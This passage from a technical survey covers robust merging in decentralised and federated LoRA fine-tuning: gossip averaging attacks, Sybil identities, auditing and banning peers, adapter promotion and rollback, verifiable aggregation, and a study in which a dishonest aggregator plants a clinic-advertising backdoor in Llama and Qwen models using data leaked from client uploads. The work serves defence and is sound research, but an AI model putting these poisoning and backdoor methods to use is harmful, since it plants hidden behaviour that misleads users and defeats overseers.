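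An attacker could avoid detection by keeping the shared A and poisoning only B. This would do little direct harm to the other peers, because CLAIR never averages weights within the shared directions. For the same reason, the peers cannot learn from each other in those directions. With a frozen common A, as in FFA-LoRA, each peer would get its own adapter back. The pairwise differences also need a lot of storage. Ten peers have 45 of them, which take up about 3 gigabytes for one 4096 by 4096 matrix at 32-bit precision.

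*CF-LoRA* (2026) accommodates differences between peers in another way. Peers first learn a shared A factor while keeping their own B factors, and the server then groups those whose B factors point in similar directions. A specialist hospital could work with similar hospitals instead of being outvoted by everyone else. But both methods produce several adapters, so a group that wants one canonical adapter still has to decide how much of a minority's update to include.

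## Aggregation with no trusted server and open entry

Even with a robust aggregation rule, peers have to trust the coordinator that applies it. They can avoid this by merging adapters among themselves, but most robust rules need access to all the updates, and no peer then sees them all. If anyone can join, there is also no firm limit on the number of bad peers.

### Gossip averaging

Dec-LoRA, the method of Ghiasvand and colleagues described at the start, uses gossip averaging. Each peer replaces its model x_i with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' models, Σ q_ij x_j, so changes take many rounds to reach the rest of the network.

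If all peers are honest and stop training, the overall difference between their models falls each round to at most a fraction ρ of its previous size. *ADF-LoRA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses ρ to measure how well a network is connected, and a lower ρ means faster agreement. On a ring where each peer weights itself and its two neighbours equally, the difference takes at most about 5 rounds to halve with 10 peers, but can take about 530 with 100.

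Plain gossip has no protection against a peer that never changes its value. Suppose every honest peer on the ring holds 0 and one bad peer always sends 10. The bad peer's neighbours move to 3.3 after one round and 4.4 after two. If no peer trains, the whole network eventually converges to 10, however many honest peers there are.

A peer could instead take the median of the models it receives and its own, but an attacker then needs a majority only in that peer's neighbourhood. A peer with four neighbours has five values, including its own, so three bad neighbours can set the median. The peer then sends the result, with a valid signature, to its remaining honest neighbour.

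If 200 of 1,000 peers are bad and each peer has four random neighbours, an honest peer has a 2.7% chance of having at least three bad neighbours. About 22 honest peers would be outvoted, even though honest peers outnumber bad ones four to one overall. An attacker who can choose its neighbours needs only three identities to outvote a particular peer.

Donev's bachelor's thesis, *Byzantine Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Learning Systems that Exchange Chunked Models* (2025), describes experiments by Syros and colleagues that support this concern. Attackers who controlled 5% of the nodes, chosen for their central positions, planted a backdoor with a high success rate while ordinary accuracy held steady. In a test of a rule similar to the trimmed mean, a backdoor planted by a small group of attackers worked every time, and training was slower than with no defence.

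### Clipping around one's own model

Centred clipping can work without a coordinator if each peer uses its own model as the centre:

x_i ← x_i + Σ q_ij (x_j − x_i) × min(1, τ/‖x_j − x_i‖)

A bad neighbour with weight q_ij can then move peer i by at most q_ij τ per round. With a weight of one third and τ = 0.3, the limit is 0.1, even if the neighbour sends a value of one million. The peer can apply this limit without seeing the whole network.

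However, clipping also slows the spread of honest information, and an attacker can stop that spread completely where honest peers have few links. Suppose one group of honest peers holds 0, another holds 1, and a single link joins them. The peer at the first group's end of the link also has a bad neighbour, which sends −1. Both neighbours' values differ from the peer's by 1, so clipping shrinks both differences equally. If the neighbours have equal weight, their effects cancel and the peer stays at 0. A second bad peer can do the same at the other end of the link by sending 2, which keeps the groups at 0 and 1 indefinitely.

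If the first peer had three honest neighbours in the other group, they would outweigh its bad neighbour. Robust gossip therefore depends on how many honest links cross the weakest part of the network, as well as on the share of bad peers. Honest peers can't easily measure this because they don't know which links are honest. (One bad peer could block both ends by sending −1 to one side and 2 to the other, but its conflicting signed messages would expose it.)

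The problem of factors and products also arises with clipping. If peers multiply the factors, clip the resulting updates and add them up, a peer with three neighbours can end a round with an adapter of four times the original rank, which it has to compress before the next round. The rank does not grow this way if all peers share a frozen A.

### Gossip with adapters

*DeCAF* (2025) notes that most research on decentralised learning has used small models and classification tasks. For adapters, Ghiasvand and colleagues tested Dec-LoRA on BERT and LLaMA-2 models and found that it performed about as well as LoRA with a central server. Their list of difficult conditions includes uneven data and compressed number formats, but not hostile peers.

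Wang and colleagues study RoLoRA's alternating training without a server. Averaging B is then no longer exact, because the peers' frozen A factors can differ while a change is still spreading through the network. If two neighbours hold (B, A) = (3, 1) and (1, 3), both products are 3. Averaging only B gives both neighbours B = 2, and their products become 2 and 6.

Their method, ADF-LoRA, trains one factor at a time but averages both in every round. In the example, both peers would then hold (2, 2), whose product is 4 instead of 3. This merge is still inexact, but the peers now hold the same factors, so their next average of B would be exact.

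They tested the method on RoBERTa-large with ten peers that met at random. Each peer trained for 20 steps in each of 150 rounds. The table gives the peers' average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | SST-2 | QNLI | QQP | MNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train and average both factors | 94.8 | 89.7 | 80.8 | 73.0 | 84.6 |
| FFA-LoRA | 93.3 | 87.6 | 79.3 | 70.6 | 82.7 |
| RoLoRA | 93.5 | 86.9 | 79.2 | 71.8 | 82.8 |
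| ADF-LoRA, switching every 5 rounds | 94.2 | 88.3 | 81.3 | 76.2 | 85.0 |

ADF-LoRA clearly beat RoLoRA, but its average score was only 0.4 points higher than that of ordinary factor averaging, which did better on two of the four tasks. FFA-LoRA, the easiest of these methods to combine with clipping, scored 2.3 points lower than ADF-LoRA.

In the ADF-LoRA paper's proof, disagreement between peers shrinks by the factor ρ every round, starting from its initial value. This bound is too strong, because peers that started with the same adapter would stay identical forever, even while training on different data. Local training has to create new differences in each round. The experiments had no attackers, and a single bad peer could distort the merge because ADF-LoRA averages the factors without limiting them.

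Peers could also pass a single adapter along a random walk through the network, each training it for a while before handing it to a randomly chosen neighbour. The peers don't average adapters, so there are no cross terms. But each bad peer on the route controls the only copy. If 5% of peers are bad and each step reaches a random peer, the chance of meeting none in 50 steps is about 8%. Only experiments with hostile peers could show how much of the damage later honest training would repair.

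### Exchanging models in pieces

Some gossip systems split each model into chunks and send a different one to each neighbour, so that no neighbour receives the whole model. Donev examined networks in which every node has three neighbours and sends each of them a third of its parameters. The receiver averages each parameter it gets with its own value for that parameter.

This protects privacy but makes most robust rules unusable. Krum compares whole updates, and a peer that holds the first third of one model and the last third of another can't calculate the distance between them. If the pieces don't overlap, the peer has only two values for each parameter, its own and a neighbour's. The median of two values is their mean, and a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest has nothing left to average. A bad neighbour therefore gets half the weight for every parameter it sends.

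If one neighbour sends only part of its adapter matrix B and another sends only part of its matrix A, the receiver can't calculate either neighbour's product BA. It can still clip the norm of each piece, but it can't determine how either full update would change the model.

In Donev's tests on CIFAR-10 images, about 19% of nodes tried either to plant a backdoor or to lower accuracy with wrong labels. Norm clipping reduced the damage but noticeably lowered the final accuracy. Sentinel, a defence that compares neighbours' models and tests them on local data, preserved accuracy but failed to stop the attacks.

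These problems arise because every neighbour sends a different piece. If one peer instead receives everyone's version of the same piece, it can compare the versions and apply a robust rule.

### Auditing and banning peers

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) uses pieces in this way. Its protocol is designed to train full models without a trusted server. It assumes that fewer than half of the peers are bad and that all peers can communicate with each other and access all the training data.

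1. A public random seed assigns each peer a batch of data. The peer computes its gradient, splits it into as many pieces as there are peers, and publishes a hash of each piece.
2. Peer 1 receives everyone's first piece, peer 2 everyone's second piece, and so on. Each merges the pieces it receives by centred clipping, publishes a hash of the result, and sends the result to everyone.
3. The peers generate a random number together. Each commits to a secret random string, and after everyone has done so, they reveal the strings and combine them. The protocol bans anyone who refuses to reveal.
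4. The random number sets a test of the merged pieces and selects a few validators, along with a peer for each to check.
5. Each validator recomputes its target's gradient instead of computing its own next one, and compares the result with the published hashes.
6. If a validator reports a mismatch, all peers repeat the calculation. They ban the target if the report is true and the validator if it is false.

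The test in step 4 catches a peer that merges its pieces incorrectly. Once centred clipping has converged, the clipped differences between the inputs and the result sum to zero. For example, with the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100 and a clipping limit of 0.5, the correct result is 1.125. The clipped differences are −0.225, −0.125, −0.125, −0.025 and 0.5, which sum to zero. If the merging peer had returned 1.2, they would sum to −0.3.

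Real pieces contain many numbers, so each peer publishes only a summary, the inner product of its clipped difference with a random direction. These summaries must also add up to zero. The merging peer can't tailor its result to the direction because it published the result's hash before anyone knew the direction. Bad peers could publish false summaries to cover for the merging peer, so the validators check those too.

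Some violations are visible only to the victim, such as a peer refusing to send it a piece. The victim can then remove the offender, but must leave as well. A bad minority can't gain a majority by abusing this rule, because its share shrinks slightly with each removal. For example, if 7 of 16 peers are bad and one of them removes an honest peer, 6 of the remaining 14 are bad.

Gorbunov and colleagues trained an image classifier with 16 peers, seven of which behaved well for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step. With two validators per step, which used an eighth of the computing power, the model recovered its earlier accuracy after every type of attack. One validator was enough for all but one type, which was designed to stay within the normal variation between peers. The protocol usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps.

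In a second set of tests, 16 machines trained ALBERT-large, a language model. Some attacks raised the loss considerably, but the model recovered much faster than it would have by restarting training from scratch.

The attacks aimed to disrupt training rather than plant backdoors. Audits should still stop a peer from adding poisoned examples, because the seed determines which data it must use. They would not catch poison already in the public data. Hospitals with private records couldn't use the protocol, since the validators need the data. The ALBERT machines all had the same type of GPU, but a volunteer group with mixed hardware might ban honest peers over rounding differences unless it used something like RepOps.

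The protocol could probably be adapted to LoRA if peers exchanged gradients after every training step. They would all start each step with the same factors, so the average of their gradients for A and B would be correct, with no cross terms. Sending one 81-megabyte gradient for the Qwen adapter would take about 6.5 seconds at 100 megabits per second. If peers instead took 30 local steps between exchanges, they would send far less data, but their factors would diverge and each audit would have to repeat 30 steps.

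### Identities and what they cost

In a Sybil attack, one person joins under many identities, which can exceed the number of bad peers the protocol tolerates. An attacker facing 100 honest peers needs 101 identities for a majority, and creating a signing key for each one takes a fraction of a second. A group can make identities harder to obtain in several ways.

| Requirement | What an extra identity costs | What an attacker can still do |
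|---|---|---|
| Invitation | The trust of an existing member | Take over one member and invite others |
| Stake | A deposit | Buy many places and avoid detection |
| Proof of work | Computing time | Use more computing power than the honest peers |
| Client check | A machine that passes | Run many such machines, or train on poisoned data |

Invitations work best in small groups whose members know each other, such as hospitals with existing agreements. The group can record who invited whom and limit the number of invitations so one bad member can't bring in a majority. But strangers with useful data have to find a sponsor.

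A stake deters only misconduct that the group can prove. If each identity requires a $100 deposit, an attacker with 101 identities must deposit $10,100, but gets it all back if the backdoor goes unnoticed. Stake can also concentrate power among honest participants, as it did with the validators in Gauntlet.

Proof of work requires a peer to solve a puzzle that takes a known amount of computation. If each identity requires only one puzzle, an attacker can build up identities in advance. A machine that solves one puzzle per hour would have 720 identities after 30 days. Peers therefore have to keep doing the work for as long as their identities remain active.

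Gorbunov and colleagues use training as the proof of work. A newcomer computes gradients and publishes their hashes, but the group doesn't use these gradients or let the newcomer validate others. The newcomer becomes trusted once randomly chosen validators have approved T of its results. It is banned for a single missing or wrong result. The group also limits newcomers on probation to half the number of trusted peers.

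Suppose an attacker has one GPU and divides its time between two identities, computing honestly for the first with probability p and for the second otherwise. The expected number of identities that pass is

p^T + (1 − p)^T

With T = 10 and an even split, this is about 0.002, compared with 1 for supporting one identity honestly. An attacker's number of identities should therefore be roughly proportional to its computing power. Probation takes about 80 steps if all peers are honest and two of 16 are checked at each step.

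Gorbunov and colleagues call this a heuristic because their proofs cover only a fixed list of peers. Bad peers can approve each other without doing the work and use the time saved to support extra identities. A banned attacker can return under a new name after another probation, so attacks can continue indefinitely. The honest peers must also have more than half of the total computing power. That may be a reasonable assumption for a very large run, but an attacker could outmatch 20 volunteers who have one GPU each by renting 21 GPUs.

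Identities also affect an attacker's position in a gossip network. Donev notes that malicious peers may interfere with neighbour selection. Even if identities are hard to obtain, the group has to prevent an attacker from making three of them neighbours of the same peer.

### Screening machines at entry

*Agora* relies mainly on entry checks. Pluralis Research, the company behind it, used it between May and June 2026 to train a full 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. Each worker held only one of the model's seven consecutive sections, and 330 contributor machines took part.

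Contributors had to pass through the Authorizer, a central service that can check four things:

- whether the machine is powerful enough, which in this run meant at least 24 GB of GPU memory, 80 GB of ordinary memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second;
- whether it runs an unmodified version of the training software;
- whether other machines can reach it; and
- whether its operator has a registered account, so that the project can exclude the machine or the whole account.

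The Authorizer then signs a credential containing the participant's identity, their public key and an expiry date. When two machines connect, each checks the other's credential and asks for proof that the other holds the matching private key, without needing to contact the Authorizer. Credentials expire quickly, so the project can remove a machine by refusing to renew its credential.

The run received 3.33 million requests to join from 612 internet addresses and accepted 695. About 89% of the rejections occurred because the run already had its maximum of 60 simultaneous contributors. Less than 0.5% fell into a category that included outdated or modified software, so the figures are little evidence of how well the Authorizer detects attackers.

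An address is a poor substitute for an identity. Only 208 addresses were ever admitted, fewer than the number of contributor machines, which suggests that some participants brought several machines.

Admitted machines could influence the model directly. In one section of the model, 12 of the 16 workers belonged to contributors. The system regularly averaged a portion of the workers' weights, counting each worker in proportion to the number of examples it reported. A dishonest owner could overstate that number, as under FedAvg. The check for unmodified software is meant to prevent this, but unless the check relies on protected hardware, an owner could alter the software after passing it.

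Pluralis allowed only its own machines to calculate the averages. This kept unreliable contributors from interrupting the merge, but it also required everyone to trust the company. *Agora* describes the run as permissionless, meaning that anyone could apply, but acknowledges that it was not decentralised. The Authorizer is also a single point of failure, since someone who stole its signing key could admit any number of machines.

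In the published tests of the averaging step, machines disconnected during transfers and the system recovered well. A hostile machine would be harder to handle because it could stay connected and send weights that look normal.

### Is the problem unsolved?

The argument that nobody has solved robust merging with open entry and no trusted party rests on four premises:

1. An honest majority offers no protection unless identities are scarce.
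2. Honest peers have different data, so a group can't simply exclude unusual updates.
3. A backdoor can fit within the normal differences between honest updates.
4. Secret tests need a trusted party to keep them secret.

If all four are true, a group can't rely on voting, on comparing updates or on testing them.

Any rule that counts peers works only if identities are scarce. A group can count computing power or money instead, but then it must assume that no attacker controls most of that resource. This assumption is weakest for small adapter projects, because adapters take little computing power to train, so an attacker needs few machines to control most of it.

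The premise about different data is not always true. When the data are public and a random seed assigns each batch, as in the 2021 protocol, validators can check an update by repeating the work instead of judging whether it looks unusual. But many groups train adapters together because they can't share their data. The premise is then hard to avoid, and the bound from the last section shows that no aggregation rule can remove the resulting error.

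There is good evidence that backdoors can look normal. IndexGuard, for example, was nearly useless against some attackers that disguised their position lists. There is no proof that all backdoors can look normal, though, and smaller updates may make them weaker. Still, an attacker needs only one backdoor that works, and in a gossip network it can choose where to introduce it.

Peers can test updates without keeping the test questions secret. They can publish hashes of their updates and then use a jointly generated random number to choose questions from a large public collection, so nobody knows in advance which ones will be used. This works for general language ability, where public text is plentiful. A rare medical speciality may have too few public questions, and random questions are unlikely to contain a backdoor trigger that only the attacker knows. Peers can also test neighbours' models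 on their own private data, but this may lead them to reject a specialist whose knowledge they lack.

The premises therefore make a strong case that the problem remains unsolved for groups that have private data, admit strangers and want one merged adapter without trusting anyone, but they don't show that it is impossible to solve. Gorbunov and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring shared data, while *Agora* relies on trust in the company that runs it.

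### Exchanging predictions instead of weights

Peers could also learn from each other's answers instead of merging weights. Singh, Vissol-Gaudin and colleagues (2026) propose one such system, KNEXA-FL, in *Learning to Collaborate*.

1. Each peer trains its own adapter on private data and sends a short profile to a central matchmaker. The profile describes the peer's model, performance and past exchanges.
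2. The matchmaker selects pairs that it expects to benefit. It never receives the models.
3. One peer in the pair, the teacher, writes answers to a shared set of prompts and sends the text to the other, the student.
4. The student trains on a mixture of its own data and the teacher's answers. It then reports how much its loss fell, and the matchmaker uses the report to choose better pairs.

The peers can use different base models and adapter ranks because they exchange only text. In programming tests, matched peers solved about 50% more problems on the first attempt than randomly paired peers.

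Training on a teacher's answers instead of merging its adapter prevents several attacks. The teacher can't send an oversized matrix, or factors that look ordinary but have a reversed product. Planting a backdoor is also harder, because the teacher controls the answers but not the prompts. Before training on the answers, the student can read them and run any programs in isolation.

A malicious teacher can still give wrong or biased answers, or write programs with subtle security flaws. The system's filter protects the sender by checking outgoing text for private information, but it doesn't stop harmful answers from reaching the student. Singh and colleagues argue that the matchmaker will learn to avoid malicious peers because their students will report little benefit. But useful answers with an occasional hidden flaw could still lower the student's loss and lead to a good report. Two colluding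 peers could also give each other good reports, since the matchmaker relies on them. The experiments were designed to study performance, matchmaking, and differences in scale and data, so the claim that the design resists malicious peers remains untested.

KNEXA-FL still depends on a trusted matchmaker, although it has less power than a coordinator that merges weights. Each peer keeps its own model and decides which answers to learn from, so KNEXA-FL doesn't produce a single shared adapter. This suits organisations that want to improve their own systems, but not a group that wants to publish an adapter together.

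## Accepting the merged adapter, checking the aggregator and undoing mistakes

In most systems, one coordinator merges the updates, and every peer trains from the adapter it publishes. A software fault can corrupt the merge, or a dishonest coordinator can publish a different adapter. Peers therefore need to check the published adapter before they train from it, and to be able to return to an earlier version if the check misses a problem.

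### From candidate to canonical adapter

A merged adapter starts as a candidate. It becomes canonical when the coordinator updates a pointer, the record of which version peers should train from. If merging and updating the pointer are separate steps, the group can test the candidate before anyone depends on it.

In CrowdTensor, the volunteer project described at the start, they were a single event when a reviewer examined the code. The server merged the accepted updates and moved the pointer in one operation. In a reply to *CrowdTensor volunteer-training Beta and Draft Qwen2.5-7B GSM8K Campaign RFC*, the reviewer called this sensible for a controlled system but proposed more steps for the planned campaign:

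1. The server merges the accepted updates and saves the result as a candidate that nobody can alter, with a record of its parent and of the updates that went into it.
2. It checks the structure, for instance that every expected matrix is present.
3. While the merged adapter is still in memory, the server runs the model on a few fixed inputs and records the outputs.
4. A fresh process loads the saved files and runs the same inputs. Its outputs should match the recorded ones.
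5. The fresh process runs the inputs again with the adapter switched off. The outputs should now differ by roughly the expected amount.
6. If every check passes, the server promotes the candidate by moving the pointer. Otherwise it quarantines the candidate, leaves the pointer where it was and issues no work based on it.

Comparing the reloaded adapter's outputs with the recorded ones catches errors in saving and loading. Switching the adapter off catches an adapter that never took effect, perhaps because the software failed to attach it. The group needs both tests because an adapter can be active even if it loaded incorrectly.

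An adapter that loads without errors can still make the model worse. The reviewer would measure task accuracy only after promotion, which may suit a project whose members trust each other. A group that admits strangers should test the candidate for accuracy and backdoor triggers before promotion. Otherwise, a backdoored adapter could become everyone's starting point before anyone tests it.

Peers are idle while these tests run. If the tests can't keep up, the reviewer would let peers work from unchecked candidates for at most K versions, and discard that work if a check fails. With K = 3 and twenty peers, a failure would waste up to 60 peer-rounds of training. The reviewer doesn't recommend a particular K, because it should depend on measured testing times and the number of people available to review problems.

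### What CrowdTensor measured

CrowdTensor's 256-step run raised accuracy from 71.875% to 74.219%, which would be three more correct answers on a test of 128 questions. The gain passed the threshold the project had set in advance, even though the uncertainty interval included zero. The run is better evidence of reliability than of improved accuracy, because training continued after the project replaced the entire worker, a machine with two GPUs, at step 128.

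According to the reviewer, an earlier attempt improved the validation loss, but correct answers on a development set fell from 105 to 95 out of 128. The project rejected that adapter, although a rule that promoted any candidate with a lower loss would have accepted it. Before the final attempt, the project fixed the learning rate, the amount of training, the measure of success and the threshold, and set aside new questions for the test.

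The reviewer would use one set of questions to decide whether to extend the planned campaign from 256 steps to 1,024, and reserve a second set for the final version. The second set could be used only once, even if the result was disappointing. Continuing would also require working rollback procedures and enough reviewers, however good the score was. The reviewer adds that giving one person three roles doesn't give them more time or provide a backup.

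CrowdTensor controls enrolment and does not claim to be safe against open adversaries. It has not yet demonstrated a run across independently owned machines. Its results show that the training works among cooperating machines, but neither those results nor the reviewer's checks test resistance to poisoning.

### The same file, different outputs

The reviewer also saved the Qwen adapter and reloaded it in the same software setup. All 392 of its matrices and the model's outputs on the fixed inputs matched. When the reviewer prepared the base model differently, the matrices still matched but the outputs changed.

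Another test compared three ways of loading an artificial rank-8 adapter onto a model with 135 million parameters. One kept the adapter's weights in 32-bit format, and the other two converted them to 16-bit. With the adapter off, all three gave identical outputs. With it on, the 32-bit version's raw output scores differed from the others' by 0.03 on average and 0.17 at most. The difference was about 3% of the adapter's total effect.

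The reviewer built this adapter to make the effect visible, so the test doesn't show that Qwen's answers would get worse. But a digest of the adapter file can't rule out such differences, so the reviewer suggests that the promotion record also specify how to prepare and compress the base model, how to load the adapter, and which number format it should have once loaded. Peers could then run the fixed inputs themselves before training. Agreeing on one format is better than tolerating a 3% difference, because that tolerance would also let a small deliberate change pass.

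### Rolling back

If the group finds a fault before promotion, quarantine is enough. After promotion, peers may already have trained from the bad version, and the coordinator has to roll back by making an earlier adapter canonical again.

Restoring only the adapter can bring the fault back. CrowdTensor's server also keeps a velocity, which carries the adapter further in the direction of recent merges. A typical rule is

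v ← 0.9v + merged change

adapter ← adapter + v

Suppose the adapter is a single number, the adapter and its velocity v both start at 0, and a bad merge adds 10 to each. If the coordinator resets the adapter to 0 but leaves v at 10, the adapter moves to 9 in the next round and to 17.1 in the round after, even if every new update is zero. It approaches 90, nine times the original error. The reviewer would therefore restore the adapter, its configuration, the velocity and the step count in one operation. Under FLoRA or FedEx-LoRA, the coordinator would also have to restore the altered base weights.

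The coordinator must also deal with work that peers began before the rollback. The stale result that CrowdTensor's server refused, described at the start, came from a test of how the server handles such work. The reviewer had made a backup before the test campaign advanced from version 0 to version 1. After the reviewer restored the backup, the server accepted the same result, because version 0 was current again.

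This is the right behaviour after a crash, since it saves honest work on a trusted version, but it is dangerous after an attack. Suppose a bad update to version 5 produced a bad version 6, and the group returns to version 5. The bad update has the correct parent again, so its sender could resubmit the same signed file. If the server checks only the version number, peers who trained on the abandoned version 6 could also submit their results once a new version 6 exists.

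The reviewer's solution is a generation number that increases with every corrective rollback. Each work assignment includes this number, and the server rejects results from earlier generations. The abandoned versions stay in the public record, marked as superseded. A single operator should be able to pause the campaign in an emergency, but resuming after a corrective rollback could require a second maintainer's agreement.

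The later a group discovers a bad update, the more work it loses by rolling back. If a backdoor enters in round 12 and the group finds it in round 40, every update after round 12 started from a contaminated adapter. The coordinator can't simply subtract the bad update, because the honest peers' later training responded to it. Returning to a clean version would mean discarding 28 rounds of everyone's work.

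### A server that adds a backdoor

Everything so far assumes that the coordinator is honest. Zhu, Dai and colleagues studied a dishonest one in *When the Aggregator Cheats* (June 2026). Their coordinator merges the clients' updates correctly throughout training but retrains the final model before releasing it. The released model answers medical questions normally but recommends a particular clinic when a user asks for a suggestion.

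The server has no access to the clients' data, but it can learn enough from their uploads to have another language model write similar examples. The table shows why this matters, using results from full-model training of Llama-3.1-8B by four clients. Another language model scored the answers out of 10.

| Text used to plant the backdoor | Advertisement appears | Quality on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
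| None (honest merge) | – | 7.69 |
| Invented from the topic alone | 93% | 4.67 |
| Public medical data from another source | 32% | 5.75 |
| The clients' own data | 95% | 7.47 |
| Examples based on the clients' uploads | 95% | 7.41 |

Without the leaked information, the server either damaged the model noticeably or failed to plant a reliable backdoor. The leak made the attack almost as effective as if the server had held the clients' data.

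Zhu and colleagues also tested adapters. The results below show how often the advertisement appeared.

| Model | Rank | Medical questions | Mental-health questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1024 | 93% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 512 | 75% | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1024 | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 512 | 92% | 95% |

Halving the rank weakened the backdoor in Llama but made little difference in Qwen. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to having fewer trainable weights, which also made honest training harder. Even rank 512 is far above the rank of 16 used for the Qwen adapter described earlier. Their main experiments exclude ranks of 256 and below because federated training was difficult at those ranks in their setup, so a low rank can't be relied on for protection.

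Clients have some defences of their own. They could compare versions of the model and notice an unusually large change. In the full-model tests, the last change was 2.4 to 2.9 times as large as a typical round's. However, a server could limit the size of its change to avoid detection. Clients could also train the released model a little further on their own data. This reduced the advertisement's success rate from 95% to 80% after 20 small steps, and to 8% after 100 steps, which covered about 500 examples.

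If the protocol requires the server to publish the average of the final updates, a server that publishes a retrained model instead violates it, and peers who can check the average can prove this. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless describe the server as following the protocol.

### Recomputing the merge

If the updates are public, anyone can repeat the merge. They need the parent adapter, the accepted updates, the weight given to each and the exact aggregation rule. Twenty submissions of the 81-megabyte Qwen adapter total about 1.6 gigabytes. Averaging their factors takes roughly 800 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds. To get the same digest as the coordinator, they must use the same number format and add the updates in the same order.

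One honest peer is enough to discover a false merge. If the coordinator has signed both the merged adapter and the list of accepted updates, that peer can prove the mismatch to everyone else.

Recomputing the merge reveals any unauthorised change, even if nobody understands what the change does. Searching the published adapter for backdoors can miss them. *SoK*, a survey of verifiable federated learning by Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, cites a 2022 proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that an untrusted trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect.

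If the coordinator leaves out one hospital's update and correctly averages the rest, the result will still pass a check of the calculation. The coordinator should therefore publish the digest of every submission, accepted or not, and each peer should look for its own. Peers can also repeat the admission decisions if these follow a public rule, though if validators use secret test questions, peers have to wait until the questions are published.

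The coordinator could also send a clean adapter to a hospital that is likely to check it and a backdoored one to everyone else. To prevent this, the coordinator can enter the canonical adapter's digest in a transparency log like Sigstore's. Every peer then compares that digest with the digest of the file it received.

### Proving a merge of private updates

When the updates are private, outsiders can't repeat the merge, but a coordinator can still prove that a total is correct. One method uses commitments that can be added together. Let G and H be fixed points on an elliptic curve, as in the signature scheme described earlier. Peer i hides its number x_i with a random number ρ_i and publishes

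C_i = x_i G + ρ_i H

The sum of the commitments is

Σ C_i = (Σ x_i)G + (Σ ρ_i)H

The coordinator publishes the total of the updates and the total of the random numbers, and anyone can check the equation without seeing the individual x_i. To pass the check with a false total, the coordinator would have to know how many times G must be added to itself to give H, which nobody can practically work out if the group chose the points properly. One commitment can cover a whole adapter if each entry has its own fixed point.

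VPFL, one of the 13 systems in the survey, uses commitments of this kind. For 100 clients and a small image classifier, Rizzini and colleagues list 1.3 seconds to produce the evidence and 0.7 seconds to check it.

This works only for quantities that add linearly, such as the B matrices when all peers share a frozen A. If both factors are trained, it would prove that the coordinator averaged each one correctly, but the product of the averages would still contain the cross terms. A median or Krum would need a more general zero-knowledge proof.

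General proofs can be slow even for an ordinary average. In a system called zkFL, proving one merge of 32 ResNet-50 image classifiers took 55 minutes, and checking the proof took 27. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights and the Qwen adapter has 40 million, so a proof for the adapter would probably take more than an hour per round.

Protected hardware is much faster. In a test with four clients and GPT-2, VerifiableFL needed about 5 seconds for evidence of a correct merge, 1.5 seconds for evidence of correct admission, and 2.9 seconds for evidence that everyone received the same result. But its users have to trust the hardware, and Rizzini and colleagues note that no commodity product yet provides the protected environment its design requires.

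Ten of the 13 systems can prove that the coordinator merged the updates correctly. Only two guarantee correct admission, and three guarantee that the coordinator publishes the same result to everyone, although these two guarantees are among the easiest to add. None fully solves the problem of Sybil identities. A proof of correct merging also does not protect against poisoned updates that the coordinator properly admitted.

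### Hiding updates and still inspecting them

Updates can reveal training text. Each token enters the first layer as a vector, and the gradient of that layer's weights is built from the vectors of the tokens in the batch, so someone who sees the gradient can estimate which tokens were present. An adapter of rank r limits what an observer can see, because it exposes at most r independent directions per matrix in one training step. Zhu and colleagues recovered only an unordered set of tokens, but these tended to be the most important ones. At rank 1024, an attacker who examined 5% of the uploads could plant a backdoor that worked at least 90% of the time.

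Secure aggregation addresses this by hiding individual updates. Suppose three peers have the updates 4, 5 and 6. Each pair agrees on a secret number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. If the secrets are 50 for peers one and two, −20 for one and three, and 7 for two and three, they send

4 + 50 − 20 = 34

5 − 50 + 7 = −38

6 + 20 − 7 = 19

The secrets cancel, and the coordinator gets the correct total, 15. Real systems use very large random whole numbers, so a masked value reveals nothing by itself. If the third peer's update were 600 instead of 6, it would send 613 and the total would be 609. The coordinator would see an unusual total but could not tell who caused it, and it could not run the earlier checks on the separate updates.

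The privacy gained in return may be modest in a small group. When Zhu and colleagues gave their server only the combined updates of four or six clients, the backdoor still worked 100% of the time with adapters of rank 1024. The combined updates still contained enough of the clients' medical or mental-health vocabulary to imitate their data. Adding random noise to the updates was no more effective. At the highest noise level that still allowed stable training, answer quality fell from 7.46 to 3.85 before any attack, and the backdoor succeeded 95% of the time.

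A peer can also prove that its update stays within a size limit without revealing the update. In ACORN, another system in the survey, each client's proof is only about 2 kilobytes, but producing it took 76 seconds for ResNet-20, a classifier with roughly 270,000 weights. If the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, a proof for the Qwen adapter would take about three hours. Like other size limits, this one would not stop a backdoor.

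Other protocols reveal the distances between updates, which is enough for rules such as Krum. BREA introduced this approach, and ByzSecAgg reduced its communication. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) presents a version for peers with different data.

Each peer hides its update in a random polynomial and sends every other peer the polynomial's value at a different point. Suppose two updates are 3 and 7, and the polynomials are 3 + 2x and 7 + 5x. Their difference is 4 + 3x. The peers at x = 1, 2 and 3 calculate differences of 7, 10 and 13, square them, and send the coordinator 49, 100 and 169. Only one quadratic curve passes through these three values, and at x = 0 it equals

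3 × 49 − 3 × 100 + 169 = 16

which is the squared distance between 3 and 7. The full protocol adds more randomness, so that the coordinator learns nothing beyond the distance, and extra values, so that it can correct false ones.

The coordinator then finds each update's nearest neighbours and obtains the sum of each neighbourhood in masked form, without revealing its members to the peers. It applies a robust rule to these sums, which helps with uneven data for the same reason bucketing does.

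Egger and Bitar prove that the protocol works if the number of peers is greater than both 3b and 2(z + b), where b is the number of bad peers and z is the number who may pool what they see to learn about others. For example, ten peers can tolerate two bad ones and two who pool information. The coordinator must not cooperate with any peer, because the peers share random numbers that it must not know. This is hard to guarantee when anyone can join, since the coordinator's operator could register as a peer. The distances also reveal which peers have similar updates, and so perhaps which hospitals treat similar patients.

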